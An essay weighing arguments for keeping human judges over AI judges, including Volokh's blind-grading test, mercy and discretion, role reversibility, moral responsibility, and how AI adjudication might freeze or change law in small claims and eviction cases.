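Many objections to AI judges would disappear if the technology improved enough. Engineers could in principle fix made-up legal citations, bias against speakers of a particular dialect, a preference for whichever side argues first, and the inability to question a witness. Public distrust might fade too, since much of it seems to come from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness.

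Suppose an AI made no more mistakes than the best human judges, questioned both sides and gave its actual reasons for each decision. Someone who still wanted a human judge would have to explain what the human adds, if not a better result.

### Judging a judge by the results

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that a human judge adds nothing that should count, because people should assess judges by the opinions they produce, not by how they produce them. He proposes a test named after John Henry, the American folk hero who raced a steam drill. An AI and, say, ten average judges each decide ten cases, and a panel of experts grades the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The AI passes if it does at least as well as the average judge. It doesn't have to match the best judges, because there aren't enough of them to fill the courts.

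The panel's criterion is persuasion, and Volokh requires that the experts come to believe the result is right, not merely admire the craft. This is his answer to the objection that persuasion seems an odd criterion, since a good advocate can persuade people of things that aren't true. The AI would draft the best opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the most persuasive. An expert who kept agreeing with its results would have little reason to call it a bad judge.

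Volokh's test is a sensible way to compare legal reasoning, but it would need a lot of work before a lower court could rely on it. He uses persuasion only for questions about what the law is and how it applies, and accepts that disputed facts need a different test. The panel in the deposit dispute couldn't tell from the opinion, however good it was, whether the tenant had phoned about the window. Ten cases are also too few, because an AI that made a serious mistake in one case in 20 would have a 60% chance of getting through ten without one.

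A longer and harder test could deal with most of that. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) rejects the whole approach, arguing that even an AI that accurately predicted how a good judge would decide would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than the reasons that ought to decide the case.

Volokh had already considered a similar objection, using two imaginary machines. Judge Hal applies legal rules that programmers have given it. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. If experts found Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh would appoint Robby. That choice is hard to fault if all anyone wants from a judge is the right answer. Correlations might break down in an unfamiliar case, but a good enough test would show that the results had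 become worse. The remaining arguments for a human judge therefore depend on people being owed something besides the right answer.

### Discretion and mercy

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover roller skates. Hart called this kind of uncertainty "open texture". Lawmakers have to use general words and can't foresee every case, so when it's unclear whether a rule applies, a judge has to choose.

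Lower courts deal with such words all the time. In the deposit dispute, someone has to decide what counts as fair wear and tear and what a reasonable price for cleaning is. The argument for a human judge is that rules will always leave gaps like these, that filling them takes judgment, and that only a human can supply it. Hart's account supports the first two steps but doesn't establish the third. An LLM can weigh scuffed walls against a three-year tenancy and pick an answer. The argument was much stronger when "AI" meant coded rules, which can't settle questions their authors didn't provide for.

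Equity involves correcting the law as well as filling its gaps. Aristotle thought that a general law sometimes gives the wrong result in a case the lawmaker didn't foresee, and that a judge should then correct it as the lawmaker would have done. Posner and Saran found in experiments that LLMs were more formalist than judges, and they suggest that the willingness to depart from a rule may be a human strength.

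Judges in the lower courts have less of this freedom than the argument implies. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), a conversation with the law professor Rapoport, Norton, the chief judge of an American bankruptcy court, says that bankruptcy judges have only a limited ability to "do equity". If the law and the evidence compel a decision that sets a bad precedent, Norton says, "I will hold my nose and do it." Norton might add a footnote regretting the result, urge the appeal court to reconsider, or warn the lawyers beforehand that they would do better to settle, all of which an AI could also do.

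An AI judge could also weigh sympathetic facts if told to. Volokh points out that his panel could mark opinions for wisdom and compassion as well as legal accuracy, and choose whichever judge scored best. GPT-4o responded badly to instructions of this kind in the war crimes experiment, so telling a model to be humane isn't always enough. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a better model might not have this fault.

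Mercy may be one part of judging that no improvement in AI could take over. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that a humane legal system depends on mercy, which can't be automated "even in principle". According to *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), UConn School of Law's summary of a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave in February 2026, justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved, so legal rules can't fully explain it. The summary concludes only that mercy will be "far harder to automate".

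Unlike a program that follows fixed rules, an LLM can propose leniency that no rule calls for. *Mercy in Context*, a law review article, describes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that a merciful judge considers a defendant's life, including past and present hardship, much as a reader follows a character in a novel. An LLM can read the same life story and propose a shorter sentence. It presumably can't feel a wish to punish and then hold back, so perhaps its leniency isn't mercy, though a defendant who gets the same reduction might not care about the difference.

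Human mercy is also unequal, which is a wrong in itself. According to *Mercy in Extremis, In-Group Bias, and Stranger Blindness*, people find it harder to recognise when a stranger merits mercy than when a friend does. If one defendant reminds a judge of his own son and the next does not, the judge may give the first a lighter sentence, and the second has good reason to resent it. Tuckness and Parrish (2014), in *The Decline of Mercy in Public Life*, argue that mercy lost standing because Enlightenment ideas of impartiality and equality put it in tension with justice, and they want to restore it. An AI could offer the same leniency to everyone in the same position, but it would then be close to a rule, because everyone could count on it.

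Leniency raises a simpler problem in civil cases. A court that lets a tenant off £200 gives away the landlord's money, whereas a light sentence for a burglar gives up some of the state's claim to punish. A court can often give a debtor more time to pay instead, and even now that doesn't always require a judge. If a debtor admits a debt and the creditor rejects the proposed instalments, English court staff can set the rate from a form that lists the debtor's income and outgoings.

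### What courts might stop wanting

An AI that could exercise discretion well might still lead courts to use less of it. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) predict that AI will encourage a shift towards "codified justice", which favours standard treatment over discretion, because AI offers efficiency and at least an appearance of impartiality. They expect this shift to favour AI in turn. They call discretionary moral judgment "equitable justice" and expect AI to affect it most in criminal cases and appeals.

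Suppose a court used AI to decide whether evictions were reasonable. Auditors could easily check whether tenants with the same arrears got the same result, but would find it much harder to check whether the AI had given a tenant's illness enough weight. The ministry might respond with a scoring guide that assigned fixed points to each month of arrears and to a serious illness. Results would become more consistent, and the remaining human judges would start to look arbitrary by comparison, which would be a reason to automate their cases too. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues more generally, in a position paper on computational law, that tools change the ends they serve, and that a legal system that measures efficiency may end up prioritising "what is countable over what counts".

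Codified justice isn't necessarily worse, and it is much older than AI. On one ground for possession, an English judge must already evict a tenant whose arrears have reached a set level, however sympathetic the tenant is. Parliament debated that rule and can repeal it. But if a court adopted a scoring guide because it made the software easier to audit, and the guide gave less weight to a tenant's illness, nobody would have voted for that change. Better AI wouldn't prevent such changes, and could speed them up by making automation more attractive.

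Some of the other problems that *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* warns about seem easier to fix. One is that AI will make the legal system harder to understand. An LLM can explain a judgment in plain words to a tenant who has no lawyer, which helps as long as the explanation gives the real reasons for the judgment.

### Could the judge have been the defendant?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect objections based on accuracy to "wear thin" as machines improve, so they look for one that doesn't depend on it. They argue that people in a democracy govern themselves as equals, so anyone who judges others should be exposed to the same kind of judgment, and the two could in some meaningful sense have swapped places. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could be defendants themselves one day. Nobody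 can jail or evict a machine, so they conclude that a machine's judgment can't be a form of self-rule and that courts won't be ready for robot judges until they have robot defendants.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would keep some human judgment even if machines became better "in every utilitarian sense". They call their reason deontic, meaning that it concerns what people owe one another whatever the consequences. A judge who could be put on trial might also take more care, but that would not be a reason to prefer a human here, because we are assuming that the AI's results are just as good.

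Insisting that defendants be judged by their equals could mean convicting more innocent people. Suppose that jurors would wrongly convict 30 out of every 1,000 innocent defendants and an AI would convict ten. Keeping the jurors would then mean 20 more wrongful convictions per 1,000. Somebody would have to justify that to those 20 people, most of whom would probably have preferred the AI.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies more directly in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, arguing that reversible roles are a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which a court with AI judges might achieve in another way. For instance, one purpose of the ideal could be to stop a privileged group from imposing harsh judgments that its own members never face. An AI belongs to no such group, although the ministers and companies that control it may. A legislature could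 address this by sending those ministers' and companies' own disputes to the same AI. This argument seems right, but it doesn't answer someone who values self-rule for its own sake, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson apparently do.

Human judges don't fit the ideal very well either. An English district judge may well get a parking charge and dispute it, but is unlikely to face eviction for rent arrears. So in the lower courts, judge and defendant could most easily swap places in the cases where the least is at stake. The judge could legally be evicted, which may be all the theory requires, but that would do little to reassure the tenant.

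### Whose act is it?

When a court convicts someone, it tells them on the community's behalf that they have done wrong. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in a 1965 essay that this condemnation distinguishes punishment from penalties such as parking tickets. The legal scholar Robert Cover stressed in 1986 that a judge's words also lead to the use of force, because other people act on them when they lock up a prisoner.

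These ideas suggest an argument from responsibility. Somebody should have to answer morally for condemning or coercing a person, and they can do so only if they can deserve blame. Software can't deserve blame, so a person must make the decision. The argument doesn't depend on who corrects a mistake or pays compensation for it, so even a perfect appeal system wouldn't remove the need for a person to decide.

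One objection is that the legislators who authorised an AI and the minister who put it into use would still be to blame for its decisions. Volokh goes further. He values a judge's oath and sense of personal responsibility only as means to fair and sound decisions, so in his view a court can do without the oath if it can get those decisions another way.

If software decided possession claims, a minister could answer for that policy, but would probably never have heard of the tenant who lost her home under it. Nobody would have decided that she should lose it, although bailiffs would make her leave. If a human judge had decided, she could at least say that a particular person had considered her case and got it wrong. Having a judge sign the order unread wouldn't help, because she would have someone to blame but still nobody would have decided her case.

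Posner seems to want something similar when a case is evenly balanced. In his April lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School, he said he would rather have a person than an LLM flip the coin, "so we can argue about it". A human's coin toss is no more accurate than an LLM's, so he must value having a person to argue with. He also described human judges as part of an "enormously complex institutional structure" in which courts respond to one another and to political pressure. Both remarks fit supreme court rulings, which people argue about for decades, better than an unpublished small claims judgment that only the two parties are likely to discuss.

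In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq concludes that arguments like these don't support a general right to a human judge. He considers arguments based on accuracy, on people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, on the state's duty to treat people as individuals, and on the harm that machine decisions do to others. He would usually prefer to give people a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

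Huq wrote about predictive tools, such as those used in bail and welfare, before LLMs could write a judgment. His doubts about participation and reasons may be stronger now, since an LLM can read a tenant's account and respond to each point in it. But he argues against a general right to a human decision, so someone can agree with him about welfare payments and still think that only a human should send someone to prison.

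### A £200 debt and a family's home

Much of this debate concerns cases that lower courts rarely or never hear. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their argument on criminal juries, and Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, discusses only the work of appeal judges. Their arguments therefore apply to some everyday cases better than others.

| Argument | £200 debt | Eviction, or where a child lives | Prison |
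|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Applies, but better AI could answer it | The same, with more at stake | The same, with more at stake |
| Mercy | Hardly applies | Applies mainly to timing in evictions | Applies fully |
| Role reversal | Applies weakly | Applies, though few judges face eviction | Applies fully |
| Responsibility | Applies weakly | Applies to the coercion | Applies to both coercion and condemnation |

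An order to pay £200 doesn't condemn anybody. People owe money because they lost a job or disagreed about a bill, and under Feinberg's distinction, such an order is even further from punishment than a parking ticket. Most of its coercion comes later, if the debtor doesn't pay and the creditor asks for bailiffs. Someone who takes the responsibility argument seriously could therefore accept an AI judgment for £200 but insist that a person decide whether to send the bailiffs. That would be stricter than current English practice, in which a creditor with a county court judgment can usually get a warrant for bailiffs without a judge considering the case again.

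Volokh suggests a way to test AI on small claims. A consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and the range of acceptable results, and approve an AI arbitrator only if it stayed within that range. The groups might well agree on what is acceptable for a £200 debt. Tenants' groups and landlords seem less likely to agree on how ill a tenant must be to keep her home.

Minor offences are harder to classify. A fixed penalty for speeding is close to Feinberg's example of a parking ticket, but a conviction for theft marks the person as a thief, even if the sentence is only a small fine. When a child's home is in dispute, the court usually condemns neither parent, but it may order the child to live apart from one of them for years. That is a strong reason to want a person who will answer for the decision, even if the law allows no appeal to mercy.

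### Who would change the rules?

Small claims also matter to people outside the case, because they sometimes change the law. In 2013 Barry Beavis left his car in a retail park in Chelmsford for almost an hour longer than the two hours allowed, and the operator, ParkingEye, demanded £85. The county court treated the claim as a test case. Under the traditional rule, a contract couldn't impose a charge for breaking it unless the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss, and ParkingEye had lost nothing. The UK Supreme Court rewrote that rule in 2015. It held that such a charge is valid unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, such as keeping spaces free, and Beavis had to pay.

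An AI that faithfully applied the old rule might have ruled for Beavis, and for every driver like him. ParkingEye would then have had thousands of charges at stake in an appeal, while a tenant with a good argument against an outdated rule would have only their own case. If machines decided the ordinary cases and the law changed only through appeals, it would change mostly on points that mattered to parties who are often in court. That already happens to some extent, but a human judge can now draw attention to a bad rule, as Norton does, even when neither party has the money to fight it.

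Volokh quotes a worry from Re and Solow-Niederman that AI judges might be "fundamentally unchanging" while the world around them changed. In response, he proposes replacing the AI judges regularly. A court could hold a new competition every three years, so that the winner reflected current attitudes as well as better technology. To prevent sudden swings, the human evaluators could serve staggered 18-year terms. For the most controversial questions, he imagines a human council that could review the AI judges' decisions.

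But it would be an odd way to make law, because a new model could change how thousands of deposits are treated without anyone having argued the point. Volokh also mentions in a footnote that reliance on AI might leave far fewer people who know the law. The evaluators would have to be drawn from this smaller group.

Turning legal rules into algorithms can also make them harder to change, as Rebecca Crootof warns in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019). In Chinese courts, for example, software gives judges an "abnormal judgment warning" if a proposed outcome departs significantly from past data, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Regulate AI* (2023). Such a warning may catch careless mistakes, but it would also flag the first judge to reject a bad rule.

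Some changes in the law begin when a court notices a wrong that earlier courts had accepted. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch to argue that law can help people see what matters morally, and that AI adjudication disrupts this. For centuries, English lawyers accepted that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. A trial judge rejected this immunity in 1990, and the House of Lords abolished it the following year. A model trained on the earlier cases would have had plenty of authority for applying the rule. It might also have identified the rule as indefensible, since critics had written about that too. An AI might be the first to object to such a rule, but a court that had chosen its AI for fidelity to precedent would probably treat the objection as a fault.

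Parliament can change any of these rules, but it has little time for deposits and parking charges, and it needs to hear about the problem first. Courts could keep a supply of such cases by sending a random share of trials to human judges. Two per cent of the county court's 54,000 trials in 2025 would have been about 1,080. The selection would have to be at least partly random, because a system that referred only unusual cases would not have referred an £85 parking claim that looked like all the others. The judges would also need to publish their decisions and have an easy way to send a doubtful rule to a higher court, since small claims judgments bind only the parties.
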